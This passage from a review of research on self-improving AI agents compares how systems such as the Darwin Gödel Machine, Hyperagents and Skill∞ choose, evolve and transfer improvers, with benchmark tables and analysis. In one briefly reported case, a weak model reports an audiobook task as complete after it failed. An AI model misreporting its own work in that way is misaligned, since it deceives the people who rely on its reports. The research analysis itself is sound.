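Ren and colleagues later ran the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine three times each on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of harder repair jobs. The DGM averaged 86.7% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine 88.3%, a difference of one task. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's clearest advantage there was speed, as it took 16 hours and the DGM took 43. Choosing parents by lineage may still be better than choosing them by score, but these experiments provide little evidence that it is.

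### Leaving the score out

ELITE, which Ren and colleagues designed to search without task results, takes five steps in each of its ten rounds:

1. A language model reads the current agent's source code and a short history of earlier changes, then proposes seven improvements.
2. A coding agent implements each improvement in a separate copy of the current agent.
3. Scripts check that each copy compiles, loads and keeps the interfaces it needs. They discard any copy that fails.
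4. The coding agent reviews summaries of the remaining copies, reads the full changes in the most promising ones, and rewrites the compatible ideas as a single new version.
5. If the new version passes a stricter set of checks, including a trial run of its main program, it becomes the current agent. Otherwise the old one stays.

For example, one copy gained the ability to read very long command output, another reported whether a command had failed, and the combined version did both.

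The table shows the results with the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine used the SWE-bench Pro tasks to guide their searches, but no system used the other two benchmarks in this way.

| | SWE-bench Pro | SWE-bench Verified | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 60.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| DGM | 86.7% | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 88.3% | 65.3% | 64.7% |
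| ELITE | 85.6% | 73.3% | 69.3% |
| ELITE, keeping the top-scoring copy instead of combining ideas | 91.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| ELITE without the validity checks | 59.4% | 51.3% | 45.3% |

ELITE came within three points of both competing methods on SWE-bench Pro without using a score, and beat them on the other benchmarks. The variant that kept the top-scoring copy showed the same trade-off. It had the best result on the tasks used for selection and lower results elsewhere, which would be expected if selecting by score partly fits a scaffold to those tasks. However, that variant was run only once, and a single task on either transfer benchmark changes the score by two points. With another model, Qwen-3.7-Plus, ELITE reached 45.6% on SWE-bench Pro, while single runs of the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 50.0% and 48.3%.

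The validity checks mattered far more than the score. Without them, ELITE ended slightly below its starting point on SWE-bench Pro and far below it on the other two benchmarks. Like the DGM's check for basic editing, the validity checks select for part of the skill needed for self-modification without using scores.

One ELITE run helps explain why such different searches reached similar scores. In the first round that produced an accepted version, six of the seven copies scored between 76.7% and 83.3% on SWE-bench Pro, and the seventh scored 3.3%. The combined version scored 81.7%, and the rest of the run added only five points. The starting agent was therefore good enough at making improvements to produce four fifths of the total gain in one round. Like the original DGM agent, it could edit a file only by overwriting all of it, so there were obvious improvements to make. When almost any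 first change helps this much, the choice of later parents can make little difference.

Progress was more gradual when Ren and colleagues started from mini-swe-agent, an established human-designed scaffold, and used Claude Opus 5.5. The score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 71.7% to 73.3% with the first accepted version, 80.0% with the third and 83.3% with the sixth. This is a single run with no control that selects by score, but it shows that a search without scores can still make progress after the first round.

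### Asking a model to compare agents

Fu and colleagues' system, SIFT, combines benchmark scores with a language model's reading of the code. After a new agent passes a quick check on four tasks, a judge model compares its program with an existing agent's and picks the one it expects to perform better. The judge repeats this comparison with up to ten of the strongest agents in the archive.

The system turns these wins and losses into one ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each agent i a strength θᵢ such that

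P(i beats j) = θᵢ / (θᵢ + θⱼ).

So an agent with strength 3 should beat an agent with strength 1 in three out of four comparisons. The system finds the strengths that best fit all the results so far, with a small adjustment so that a few early wins don't produce an extreme value.

An agent's chance of becoming the next parent is proportional to

e^(−(b + a)) / (1 + v),

where b is its rank according to the judge, a is its rank by benchmark score, and v is the number of times it has already been a parent. The best rank is 0. An agent that leads both rankings and has not yet been a parent has a weight of 1, and one that comes second in both has about 0.14. After the leader has been a parent seven times, its weight drops to 0.125, so an unused runner-up becomes slightly more likely. A new agent borrows its parent's score until its own tests are finished, which lets the search build on it immediately.

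With o3-mini solving the tasks and GPT-5.4 as the judge, SIFT scored 35.1% on the full Polyglot benchmark. Three more runs scored between 32.0% and 35.6%. SIFT scored 29.8% without a judge and 31.6% with the weaker GPT-5-mini as the judge.

The judge was most useful for spotting misleading scores. In a search on Terminal-Bench, the top-scoring agent solved 19 of the 50 search tasks, and the agent the judge preferred solved 18. Fu and colleagues then tested both three times on all 89 tasks. The top scorer averaged 28.1%, slightly less than the starting agent's 29.2%, while the judge's preferred agent averaged 36.7%. The top scorer's main new feature was a routine for checking its own work, but a setting left it switched off. The judge had pointed out from the code alone that the routine "likely does nothing on default runs".

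This is strong evidence against trusting a small difference in measured score, but it is little evidence about the coupling between coding skill and self-modification skill. The judge is asked which agent is likely to perform better, not which would be better at modifying agents. SIFT may therefore work because it estimates coding skill more accurately than 50 noisy tests do, which would be useful even if the two skills always rose together. The judge in the best runs was also a stronger model than the one solving the tasks, so the search benefited from outside knowledge.

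### Showing the improver more than one failure

In the DGM and the Huxley-Gödel Machine, each modification starts from one agent's failure on one task. The Mendel Gödel Machine of Liu and colleagues keeps the Huxley-Gödel rule for choosing parents but gives the improver comparisons from the archive. It uses two kinds:

- **Several tasks:** The improver sees the same agent's attempts at two tasks and looks for a weakness that affects both.
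- **Other lineages:** The improver sees two agents' attempts at the same task. If one succeeded, the difference between them may reveal what the other lacks.

When neither comparison is available, the system falls back on a single failure.

Liu and colleagues explain the benefit with a simple model. The chance that a modification repairs a fault is

chance of repair = s × q,

where q is the chance that the improver works on a part that is really faulty, and s is the chance that it then repairs that part correctly. Suppose a failed task depends on four parts of the scaffold, only one of which is faulty. An improver that picks one of the four at random has a q of 25%. Now suppose the same fault also causes a second task to fail, and the two tasks have only two parts in common. The improver can limit its search to those two, which raises q to 50%. If s is 80%, the chance of a repair rises from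 20% to 40%. Perfect coding with only the first failure to go on would raise it to just 25%.

In the main experiment, both systems used the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and had the same budget of 200 task evaluations and 24 modifications. On SWE-bench Verified, the Mendel Gödel Machine rose from 68.3% to 78.3% and the Huxley-Gödel Machine to 73.3%, a difference of three tasks. The gap was larger on a Polyglot subset, where Liu and colleagues also removed each kind of comparison in turn:

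| Evidence shown to the improver | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|
| Starting agent | 50.8% |
| One failure at a time (Huxley-Gödel Machine) | 77.9% |
| Both kinds of comparison | 93.2% |
| Without comparisons across tasks | 79.7% |
| Without comparisons across lineages | 74.6% |

The version without comparisons across lineages scored lower than the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which uses neither kind of comparison. This is probably because results vary by several points from run to run, rather than because showing an agent's attempts at several tasks made the search worse. The table therefore cannot show which kind of comparison matters more. The full system leads all three alternatives by at least 13 points, which is harder to attribute to chance, although Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they ran few repetitions.

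The gain also carried over to tasks outside the search. On SWE-bench Pro, the scaffold evolved on Polyglot raised the model's score from 16.7% to 26.7%, while the Huxley-Gödel scaffold lowered it to 13.3%. On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has repair tasks in several programming languages, the Polyglot scaffold raised the score from 41.7% to 55.0%, and the Huxley-Gödel scaffold raised it to 43.3%.

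Another difference, in how the Mendel Gödel Machine samples tasks, may have contributed. It tests agents more often on tasks that some earlier agent failed, so that it has more attempts to compare. This also changes the pass rates it uses to choose parents. A cleaner experiment would keep the task sampling the same and change only what the improver reads.

### Sharing experience between agents

*Group-Evolving Agents* (Weng, Antoniades et al., 2026) lets agents share their records in every round. The system picks two parents based on each agent's score multiplied by the square root of its novelty. Novelty measures how much the set of tasks an agent solves differs from the sets that similar agents solve. Each parent contributes the changes made to its code so far, an attempt at a task it could not solve, and the log and result of that attempt. OpenAI's o1 reads the combined record and suggests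 changes for each parent, and each parent then produces one child.

The sharing system's best agent scored 71.0% on SWE-bench Verified and 88.3% on Polyglot. The best agent from a DGM-style search that produced the same number of agents without sharing scored 56.7% and 68.3%. Weng and colleagues found that the sharing system's best agent combined eight of the nine most useful features they identified, while the other search's best agent had five. The other four had also appeared in that search, but on branches that did not lead to its best agent.

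Both searches switched from Claude Haiku 4.5 to the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.5 partway through, so the scaffold cannot account for the whole rise from the starting score of 20.0% on SWE-bench. The two final SWE-bench scores also seem to come from different sets of tasks, since 56.7% fits 34 tasks out of 60 but no whole number out of 500, while 71.0% fits 355 out of 500 but no whole number out of 60. The comparison also changes both how the system chooses parents and what it shows them, so it does not isolate the effect of sharing.

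In a smaller experiment that better isolates the effect of the evidence an agent sees, Weng and colleagues deliberately put a bug into an agent's own code and counted the rounds it took to repair it. An agent with access to a working agent's record took 1.4 rounds on average over five trials, while an agent that saw only its own record took five rounds. Seeing a working example helps a lot in finding a bug, and a benchmark score does not show whether an agent will have such an example.

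### Better exploration or a weak coupling

Another possible reason breeding from the top scorer does poorly is that it explores too little. A search that tries many starting points can avoid dead ends even if every agent is equally good at making changes, or if the top scorers are the best improvers.

SIFT directly supports this. When Fu and colleagues removed the part of the formula that lowers the weight of frequently used parents, the Polyglot result fell from 35.1% to 30.1%. That is almost as large a loss as removing the judge, even though agents were still ranked the same way. The score dips in the ancestry of the DGM's best agent also fit this explanation, because a lower-scoring agent may be a promising starting point without being a skilled improver.

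Combining the greedy search with a frozen improver would help separate the two explanations. The published DGM experiments cover three of the four combinations:

| SWE-bench score | Weighted draw from the archive | Always the top scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Agents modify themselves | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| The starting agent makes every change | 39.0% | Not tested |

In the missing combination, the same agent would make every change, so choosing the top scorer could not lead to a worse improver making the changes. If the score still fell by about ten points, the likely cause would be too little exploration, but if it stayed close to 39%, the choice of improver would be the more likely cause. Each combination would need several runs. *Hyperagents* also tests these factors separately, using one control with a fixed improver and another in which the newest agent always becomes the parent.

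Until someone runs such a test, reduced exploration is the simpler explanation for the greedy result, because it accounts for the loss without assuming anything about self-modification skill. SIFT also provides separate evidence for it. DGM Greedy therefore shows that choosing parents by top score is a poor way to run a search, but it doesn't show that high-scoring agents are bad at improving themselves.

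Exploration explains less of the Mendel Gödel Machine's lead, because both systems made the same number of changes and chose parents with the same formula. Comparing lineages helps a search use discoveries from its other branches by giving the improver better information. Together with the bug-repair experiment, this suggests that improvers often fail because they cannot identify what to change, a problem that better coding alone would not solve.

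In Liu and colleagues' model, coding skill also becomes more valuable as the evidence gets better. If q is 25%, raising s from 50% to 90% adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a repair. If q is 50%, the same increase adds 20 points. The coupling between coding skill and self-improvement may therefore depend partly on the system around the agent. A search that shows its improver only one failure at a time could make the coupling look weaker than it would be with better evidence.

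## Moving an evolved improver to a new task

If improvers often fail because they cannot tell what to change, one remedy is to let them rewrite their procedure for deciding. *Hyperagents*, a March 2026 paper revised in November, does this and then moves the rewritten improvers to an unfamiliar task to test whether they have become better at improving agents in general. This test gives different improvers the same solver to work on, which never happens in a family tree of self-rewriting agents.

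### One program that contains both roles

A hyperagent is a single Python program that contains a solver and an improver. The improver replaces the DGM's fixed instruction generator and can edit its own prompt, tools, memory and control flow. An improver can therefore change how the next one makes changes.

In the starting version, the solver calls the language model once and returns the reply. The improver has a shell and a file editor, and it receives the locations of the code and earlier test results, along with the number of rounds left. Its editor can already replace a single passage in a file. The DGM's agents had to build that feature themselves, and it was the most obvious way in which better coding tools helped them with self-modification, so the improver here can't gain by adding it.

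The model, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. In a side experiment, the researchers also let the hyperagents rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which initially picked them at random. The average test score on two tasks was 0.428 with random choice, 0.491 with the agents' rules and 0.532 with the researchers' own rule. With five runs each, none of these differences was statistically significant.

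### Results in coding and outside it

On Polyglot, hyperagents did about as well as the DGM. With the same models and 80 rounds, their median score over five runs rose from 0.140 to 0.340 on the 50-exercise subset (95% interval 0.300 to 0.380), while the DGM reached 0.380. On the full benchmark, the hyperagents' score rose from 0.084 to 0.267, a slightly larger gain than the DGM's. Making the improvement procedure editable therefore gave no visible advantage in coding, but it replaced the DGM's handcrafted instructions with little loss in performance. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (2026) reports a leak in the Polyglot set-up of both systems, although the models in these runs may not have exploited it.

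The researchers also ran two non-coding tasks together for 100 rounds, paper review (predicting conference decisions) and robot reward design. For the robot, the search used a walking task, and the final test was to design a reward that makes it raise its torso as high as possible. The table gives median test scores over five runs, with 95% intervals.

| | Paper review | Robot reward design |
|---|---|---|
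| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Original DGM | 0.0 (0.0–0.510) | 0.0 (0.0–0.090) |
| DGM with instructions adapted by hand | 0.590 (0.570–0.650) | 0.348 (0.305–0.385) |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 (0.590–0.750) | 0.372 (0.355–0.436) |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 (0.0–0.130) | 0.213 (0.180–0.348) |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 (0.0–0.560) | 0.116 (0.0–0.348) |

Hyperagents scored significantly higher than the original DGM and the frozen-improver version on both tasks. The frozen-improver version achieved about half of the full system's gain on robots and none on paper review. Freezing the improver reduced the gain more on these tasks than it did for the DGM in coding.

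The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not significant on either task, but the robots behaved visibly differently. The hyperagents' reward functions almost always made the robot jump. A reward function based only on height, which makes the robot stand but not jump, scores 0.348, the same as the hand-adapted DGM's median.

The starting solver scores zero on paper review because it does not put its answers in the required format, so its score does not show how well it judges papers. One later version that accepted 99% of papers was right 49% of the time. Valid formatting and a constant answer would therefore cover most of the distance from 0.0 to 0.710. The formatting fault also affected the search, because a new version had to get at least one of ten trial reviews right before the system tested it fully on either task. An improver that overlooked the fault therefore got almost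 no credit for better reward functions.

### Measuring an improver by what it produces

To compare improvers, the researchers introduced improvement@k, or imp@k. An improver M gets k attempts to produce better versions of a starting solver A, and may build on its earlier attempts. If G is the search procedure and T the set of tasks, then

imp@k(M, A, G, T) = max S(A′, T) − S(A, T),

where S is the score and the maximum runs over the k solvers that M produced. In practice, the researchers choose the best solver by its score on validation tasks and measure the gain on separate test tasks, so a lucky test result cannot decide the choice. If a solver starts at 0.20 and the chosen version scores 0.55, the improver's imp@k is 0.35.

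The improver stays the same for all k attempts. If it could rewrite itself along the way, a poor improver that happened to find a good successor early would get credit for the successor's work, and the result would measure the whole search instead of the original improver.

The measure gives equal weight to gains of the same size, although going from 0.7 to 0.8 is usually harder than going from 0.0 to 0.1. Also, k counts only attempts, and an evolved improver may use more computation in each one by calling the model more often, up to a time limit. *Hyperagents* leaves a comparison at equal computation to later work.

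### From reviews and robots to mathematics

The new task was grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. The solver receives a problem, a proposed solution, a reference solution and marking guidelines, and awards 0, 1, 6 or 7 points. Its score is the share of its grades that match those of human experts.

The researchers took one hyperagent from each of the five earlier runs on reviews and robots. They chose it by how much its descendants had improved on it, using the average over all its descendants of

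(descendant's score − its own score) × 0.6^d,

where d is the number of generations between the two. A child that scores 10 points more than its parent counts for 6 points, and a great-grandchild with the same lead counts for about 2. Only agents with at least three descendants were eligible.

A hyperagent is one program, so the researchers had to separate its improver from its solver to move only one of them. They started with the code changes that had produced each chosen agent, then removed every change to the solver's files to isolate the improver, or every change to the improver's files to isolate the solver. They then ran each combination for 50 attempts with the improver frozen.

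| Transplanted part | Median imp@50 | 95% interval | The five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.000 | 0.000–0.130 | 0.00, 0.01, 0.00, 0.00, 0.13 |
| Solver only | 0.100 | 0.000–0.560 | 0.56, 0.10, 0.00, 0.00, 0.19 |
| Improver only | 0.620 | 0.550–0.660 | 0.66, 0.63, 0.57, 0.55, 0.62 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540–0.630 | 0.63, 0.63, 0.60, 0.54, 0.63 |

The worst run with the evolved improver gained four times as much as the best run with neither the evolved improver nor the evolved solver. Five runs is a small sample, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap that wide. Adding the evolved solver to the evolved improver produced no measurable further gain. These results are the most direct evidence so far that a search can produce a better improver, not just a better starting point for one.

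Improvers from the hand-adapted DGM produced almost no gain, with a median imp@50 of 0.0 (0.0 to 0.010). This comparison is harder to interpret because these improvers ran in the DGM's search, where a fixed generator still chose the changes, while the transplanted hyperagents chose their own. The researchers did not test the DGM's improvers in the hyperagents' search, so the generator may be as responsible for the failure as the improvers are.

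### Notes, score records and plans

The evolved improvers had developed tools that nobody had asked for. One tool recorded the score of every version on every task and calculated a trend by subtracting the average of the previous five scores from the average of the latest five. Another checked whether the solver was giving nearly the same answer every time, which exposed a reviewer that accepted 99% of papers. A third changed the improver's instructions according to how many rounds were left, calling for fundamental redesigns early and cautious repairs near the end.

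The improvers also recorded conclusions in a memory file. According to one set of notes, version 55 judged 63% of papers correctly but was too harsh, version 64 was better balanced at 61%, and version 66 had fallen to 52% because an earlier correction had gone too far. The next version was meant to combine the rigour of version 55 with the balance of version 64.

These tools help with the early steps of a self-modification, which coding benchmarks test least. They plausibly explain the transplant's success, and *Hyperagents* attributes it to them, but that attribution is based only on reading the code. Removing the memory or the score records from a transplanted improver would show how much each contributes.

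### How much the zero start matters

The grading solver also started at 0.0 because its answers were not in the required format. According to an evolved grader's prompt, about 35% of solutions are fully correct, so a solver that gave every solution full marks in the right format would score roughly 0.35, more than half of the transplant's 0.630. ProofAutoGrader, a grading prompt written by people, scores 0.670 on the same test.

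So imp@50 here reflects both a simple repair and a harder improvement in grading. Making the repair is some evidence of an improver's ability, since the original improver could also read the test results, and in three of its five runs the score was still exactly zero after 50 attempts. But noticing that every answer fails for the same reason is only a small part of improving an agent, and an improver that always does so may be no better than the original at refining a solver that already works.

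A fairer test would start from a solver whose answers the scoring program can read. In the closest run to this, a transplanted improver started with ProofAutoGrader, a strong baseline, and could keep changing. After 200 rounds, the test score had risen from 0.670 to 0.700, and accuracy on the full benchmark from 0.561 to 0.601. But the researchers give no score for an original improver that started with the same grader, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the transplant.

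The method for choosing which agents to transfer affects what the result means more than how large it is, because luck in the earlier runs cannot raise a score on mathematics grading. The formula picks agents whose descendants improved quickly, and it subtracts the agent's own score, which if anything favours low scorers. The experiment therefore shows that some evolved improvers are good in a new field, but not that the agents with the best scores on reviews and robots were the best improvers.

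### A head start that did not last

If better improvers make gains compound, a transplanted hyperagent that can keep rewriting itself should pull further ahead of one that starts from scratch. After 200 rounds, the transplanted hyperagents reached a median of 0.640 (0.550 to 0.720), and those that started from scratch reached 0.610 (0.510 to 0.680). The difference was not significant.

The transplants had already reached 0.630 after 50 attempts with their improvers frozen. Another 150 rounds in which the improver could change added almost nothing, while the system without a transplant nearly caught up. *Hyperagents* argues that small gains are meaningful near the top of the scale and that the result supports the possibility of compounding. The first point is fair, since ProofAutoGrader's 0.670 suggests there was little room left, but that also means the experiment could hardly have detected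 compounding. It found that the transplants had a head start, and progress in all these settings levelled off within a few hundred rounds.

### The transplant nobody made

The transplanted improvers all came from runs on review and robotics tasks, not from the Polyglot runs. The paper assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at improving itself, so its experiments don't measure that link.

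Researchers could use the same tools to test whether coding scores predict self-modification skill. They could take several agents from one Polyglot run, some with low scores and some with high ones, and give their improvers the same new solver. If coding scores do predict the skill, imp@50 should rise with the Polyglot score. Using both a coding task and an unrelated one would also show whether any advantage is specific to programming.

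The improvers in the existing transplant got better during a search that never scored them on repairing software. The same model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, made the changes throughout. A rising score on a coding benchmark is evidently not necessary for a better improver. The researchers report no coding scores for these improvers, so it is unknown whether they also became better programmers.

### Later tests of evolved agents and improvers

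Other groups have since tested hyperagents on new tasks, mostly by moving the finished solver. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) evolved agents on one computer game and tested them on others without further changes. Hyperagents improved in two of six transfers to a game of the same kind and in five of eight to a game of a different kind. *RecurSciBench* (2026) compared systems on 20 unseen scientific research tasks. Overall changes ranged from −3.3% to +2.6%, only two of the evolved hyperagent versions improved overall, and every version of every system got worse on at least eight tasks. These uneven results are consistent with the transplant experiment, where moving the solver alone helped little. They are not evidence against the improvers, because the tests did not use them to improve anything new.

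Moving only the improver's knowledge has gone better. In *FreeEvolve*, Kong, Hui and colleagues (2026) put the improver's method in a text file that tells a coding agent how to run a search. They then had an agent revise the file, and scored each revision by how well the agents it produced performed. The original file raised a fresh agent's score by at most 1.1 points, while the revised files, frozen before the test, raised it by 2.2 to 13.8 points. A file revised on customer-service style conversations worked about as well on two sets of abstract puzzles as files revised on the puzzles themselves. The gains were smallest on Terminal-Bench 2.1, the test closest to coding, where the base agent already solved 80.9% of the tasks.

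*Predict Before You Modify* (2026) repeats the transfer from reviews and robots to mathematics grading, but carries over only a learned predictor of how a change will turn out. Every system starts with the same untrained solver and improver, and the results favour transferring the predictor. In *Learning from Revision Consequences* (2026), the researchers froze the learned instructions for making improvements, discarded the task skills developed alongside them and ran one new round. Their method beat MetaSkill-Evolve by 1.16 points with one model and 0.55 with another. Those margins are small, and the comparison is between two learned improvers, not between a learned improver and its starting version.

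### Training a reusable improver

*Skill∞* (Tao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) builds reuse into training. A skill is a folder of instructions, scripts and reference files that an agent can open when it seems useful. One skill, the meta-skill, describes how to improve other skills. An agent following it studies a failed attempt, writes one or two new versions of a skill, tests them, has a separate reviewer check them, and chooses which to keep.

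The agent applies the same procedure to the meta-skill. The score of a meta-skill m is the average gain it produces over a set Q of practice problems:

S(m; Q) = average over q in Q of [S(skill after m has improved it) − S(starting skill)].

This measure is close to imp@k, but Skill∞ uses it for selection. Hyperagents selects agents by how well they solve tasks, and the researchers measured their skill as improvers afterwards. Skill∞ selects meta-skills only by the improvements they produce, so its search doesn't need to assume that good solvers make good improvers.

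Tao and colleagues froze the refined meta-skill and used it to write skills for 83 tasks from the SkillsBench benchmark, which span eight fields. The table shows the share of trials that succeeded, overall and in four of those fields.

| | All (83 tasks) | Software engineering (14) | Mathematics (5) | Natural science (14) | Industrial systems (11) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No skill | 45.5% | 40.0% | 36.0% | 50.0% | 23.6% |
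| Skills written by people | 56.4% | 47.1% | 40.0% | 67.1% | 41.8% |
| Skills from the starting meta-skill | 55.9% | 54.3% | 68.0% | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| Skills from the refined meta-skill | 60.7% | 65.7% | 92.0% | 57.1% | 47.3% |

The starting meta-skill accounted for 10.4 of the 15.2 points gained, or 68%, close to the frozen improver's share in the DGM. Refinement added the other 4.8 points. It raised the score in four fields, including software engineering, lowered it in three and made no difference in one.

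The main refinement was a stricter rule for choosing among versions with the same score. In one practice problem, exporting the parts of a 3D scene, the starting meta-skill had led the agent to accept two changes in a row while the same test kept failing. The agent traced the mistake to how it handled ties and added a rule to accept a tied version only if the record of its run shows progress on the fault it was meant to fix. The average gain on the practice problems rose from 0.55 to 0.83. In the later tests, the refined meta-skill accepted 54% of tied versions, compared with 83% before the refinement.

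That is an improvement in judging changes, which an agent could make without becoming a better programmer. It also accounts for nearly all the recursive improvement. The next version of the meta-skill tied with its parent, two more brought no further progress, and the search ended at its limit of four versions. Skill∞ therefore shows an improver making one useful improvement to itself, but not whether a second would be easier or harder.

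Practice and test are not fully separate either. The 3D scene problem appears to be one of the 83 benchmark tasks, though a single task can account for only 1.2 points. Tao and colleagues also tried another model and another scaffold, and the resulting skills beat human-written ones by 5.3 and 3.6 points. They did not run the starting meta-skill in those settings, so it is unclear how much of the refinement carries over to a different model.

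## Whether models that solve tasks better also improve agents better

Researchers can also look for a link between the two skills by trying several language models as the improver, keeping the solver the same, and checking whether the models that solve tasks best also write the best scaffolds. Benchmark scores differ far more between models than between two versions of a scaffold, so a strong link should be easy to see.

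### Weaker models that made themselves worse

An early version of this comparison dates from 2023, when Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, had three models rewrite their own improvers. An improver in STOP is a short Python program. It takes a program that solves some task, asks the language model for better versions and returns the one that scores highest. If u(s) is the score of a solution s, the system rates an improver I by

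rating(I) = average of u(I(s)) over a set of tasks.

The improver then tries to raise this rating by changing its own code, and each new version makes the next change. Zelikman and colleagues expected that an improver good at improving task solutions would tend to be good at improving itself too, but they noted that this is not necessarily true.

The main task was to find a pattern in strings of ten bits. Each string's label depends on whether certain hidden positions contain an odd or even number of ones, and some labels are wrong. With GPT-4, average accuracy on new examples rose over one to three rounds of self-improvement. The resulting improver also beat the original on five other problems. On one of them, finding solutions to logical formulas, the score rose from 21.2% to 75.1%.

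Self-improvement with GPT-3.5 lowered average accuracy, and only three of 25 runs gained 3% or more. Accuracy fell more slowly with the open model Mixtral because most of its changes, such as better documentation, did no harm.

The original improver scored higher with GPT-3.5 (65%) than with GPT-4 (61%), which often wrote elaborate solutions that ran out of time. GPT-3.5 also had reasonable ideas, but its code was often too simple or wrong. One of its strategies, replacing random pieces of text in a program, did little damage to a short task solution but harmed the improver's longer code.

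These failures happened mostly in implementation, the step of self-modification that depends most directly on coding skill. Later experiments test whether better coding still helps once models can make basic edits reliably.

### Seven improvers with similar results

Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied the improver and the solver separately in *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*. They used seven models, from Qwen3.5-9B, an open model with nine billion parameters, to Claude Opus 4.6. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, SkillsBench and MCP-Atlas, whose 500 requests each take several calls to external tools.

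The solver attempts tasks in batches. After each batch, the improver reads the records of the attempts and updates the scaffold for the next batch. Each task is scored with the scaffold in use when the solver attempted it, so an update cannot raise the score on the tasks it was based on.

If S(f) is the score of solver f with the starting scaffold and S(f, e) is its score when improver e makes the updates, Lin and colleagues use three measures:

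gain(f, e) = S(f, e) − S(f)

improver's skill(e) = average of gain(f, e) over three fixed solvers

solver's benefit(f) = largest gain(f, e) over three fixed improvers.

The fixed models in both cases were Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-235B. The table shows each model's skill as an improver, in percentage points, next to its score as a solver. Lin and colleagues did not test Qwen3.5-9B as a solver.

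| Improver | Own score on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on SWE-bench Verified | Gain on MCP-Atlas | Gain on SkillsBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Not tested | 6.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 7.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 8.2 | 0.6 | 1.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 5.9 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 8.0 | 2.3 | 2.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 7.4 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
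| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 7.4 | 3.6 | 2.3 |

The best and worst improvers were at most 3.1 points apart on any benchmark. The solvers differed far more, with Opus scoring 36 points higher than Qwen3-235B on MCP-Atlas before any updates. Qwen3-32B solved only 3.6% of the SWE-bench tasks itself, yet its updates raised the solvers' scores by 7.8 points, slightly more than Opus's updates did.

For the six models with both kinds of score, the correlation between a model's own score and the gain from its updates is 0.04 on SWE-bench Verified, 0.26 on SkillsBench and 0.58 on MCP-Atlas. With so few models, even 0.58 could be due to chance. But the claim that solving skill makes no difference fits the coding result (SWE-bench Verified) much better than the tool-use result (MCP-Atlas).

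One SkillsBench task suggests that a small model can keep up because the update takes little programming once the improver has identified the missing step. The solver had to count job events within ten-minute sessions. Without an added skill, Opus did not filter for one type of event and scored 0.67. Qwen3.5-9B and Opus each wrote a skill with the same five steps, and Opus scored 1.0 with either skill.

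The nine-billion-parameter model's overall results were close to Opus's, but its lead on SkillsBench may be luck. It was the best of the seven improvers for Sonnet and Qwen3-235B and the worst for Opus. The 3.1-point spread on SkillsBench amounts to about eight tasks across all three solvers.

The averages also include solvers that had little room to improve. On SWE-bench Verified, Qwen3-235B gained between 14 and 19 points, depending on the improver, while neither Claude solver gained more than four. If a solver has almost nothing to gain, an excellent improver can't raise its score much more than a mediocre one can. The averages also give equal weight to tasks from the first batches, which the solver attempts before the improver has had much chance to help. The experiment therefore rules out a large advantage for strong models in this setting, but not a small one.

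### Why mid-level solvers benefited most

The choice of solver mattered more than the choice of improver. On SWE-bench Verified, models with mid-range scores benefited most from updates. Lin and colleagues investigated why weaker models benefited less by recording how often each solver on SkillsBench opened a skill and how often it followed a skill it had opened.

| Solver | SWE-bench Verified, starting score | Largest gain, in points | Opened a skill | Followed an opened skill |
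|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 3.6% | 4.4 | 25% | 14% |
| Qwen3-235B | 20.7% | 19.3 | 96% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 26.2% | 15.8 | 45% | 44% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.0% | 2.4 | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 2.8 | 96% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 74.2% | 2.6 | 96% | 76% |

The strong models already solved most of the tasks that a better scaffold might have helped with. Qwen3-32B had the most room to improve but often failed to use the help. In one task, it chose the right skill but put the command to open it inside a longer reply with its analysis and plan. The environment accepted the command only on its own, so the skill never opened.

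In another task, Qwen3-32B opened a skill for turning an essay into an audiobook. The skill listed alternative speech tools in case one failed. The first attempt failed because a file was missing, but the model never tried the alternatives and reported the task as complete. Weak models also followed instructions less closely as a task went on. A language-model judge rated how well Qwen3-32B followed its skills at 0.52 just after it opened them and 0.13 at the end. The ratings for Opus were 0.89 and 0.80.

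The pattern is less regular outside coding. GPT-OSS-120B gained the most on MCP-Atlas, and Claude Haiku 4.5 gained the most on SkillsBench, where it started at 5.8%. Qwen3-235B started at a similar score on SkillsBench but gained only 1.1 points.

A low score after a change therefore does not prove that the improver chose badly, because the solver may not have followed a useful instruction. This problem is smaller when an agent rewrites the program around the model. For example, the DGM's retry feature runs automatically after a failed attempt, so it doesn't depend on the model following an instruction.

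### Eleven improvers with very different results

Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI4AI at Test-Time*, found large differences between improvers. They asked eight models to build a scaffold for GPT-5.4-mini and ran one of them, Claude Opus 4.7, at four levels of reasoning effort, for eleven settings in all.

The tasks were questions from four benchmarks about what people know, believe and want. In a typical question, someone moves an object while another person is away, and the solver has to say where that person will look for it. Each improver could test its scaffold on 195 questions with known answers, and the final test used 3,900. The improver worked in an ordinary coding environment and could write any program that would run on new questions.

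The table shows average accuracy across the four benchmarks. GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a scaffold.

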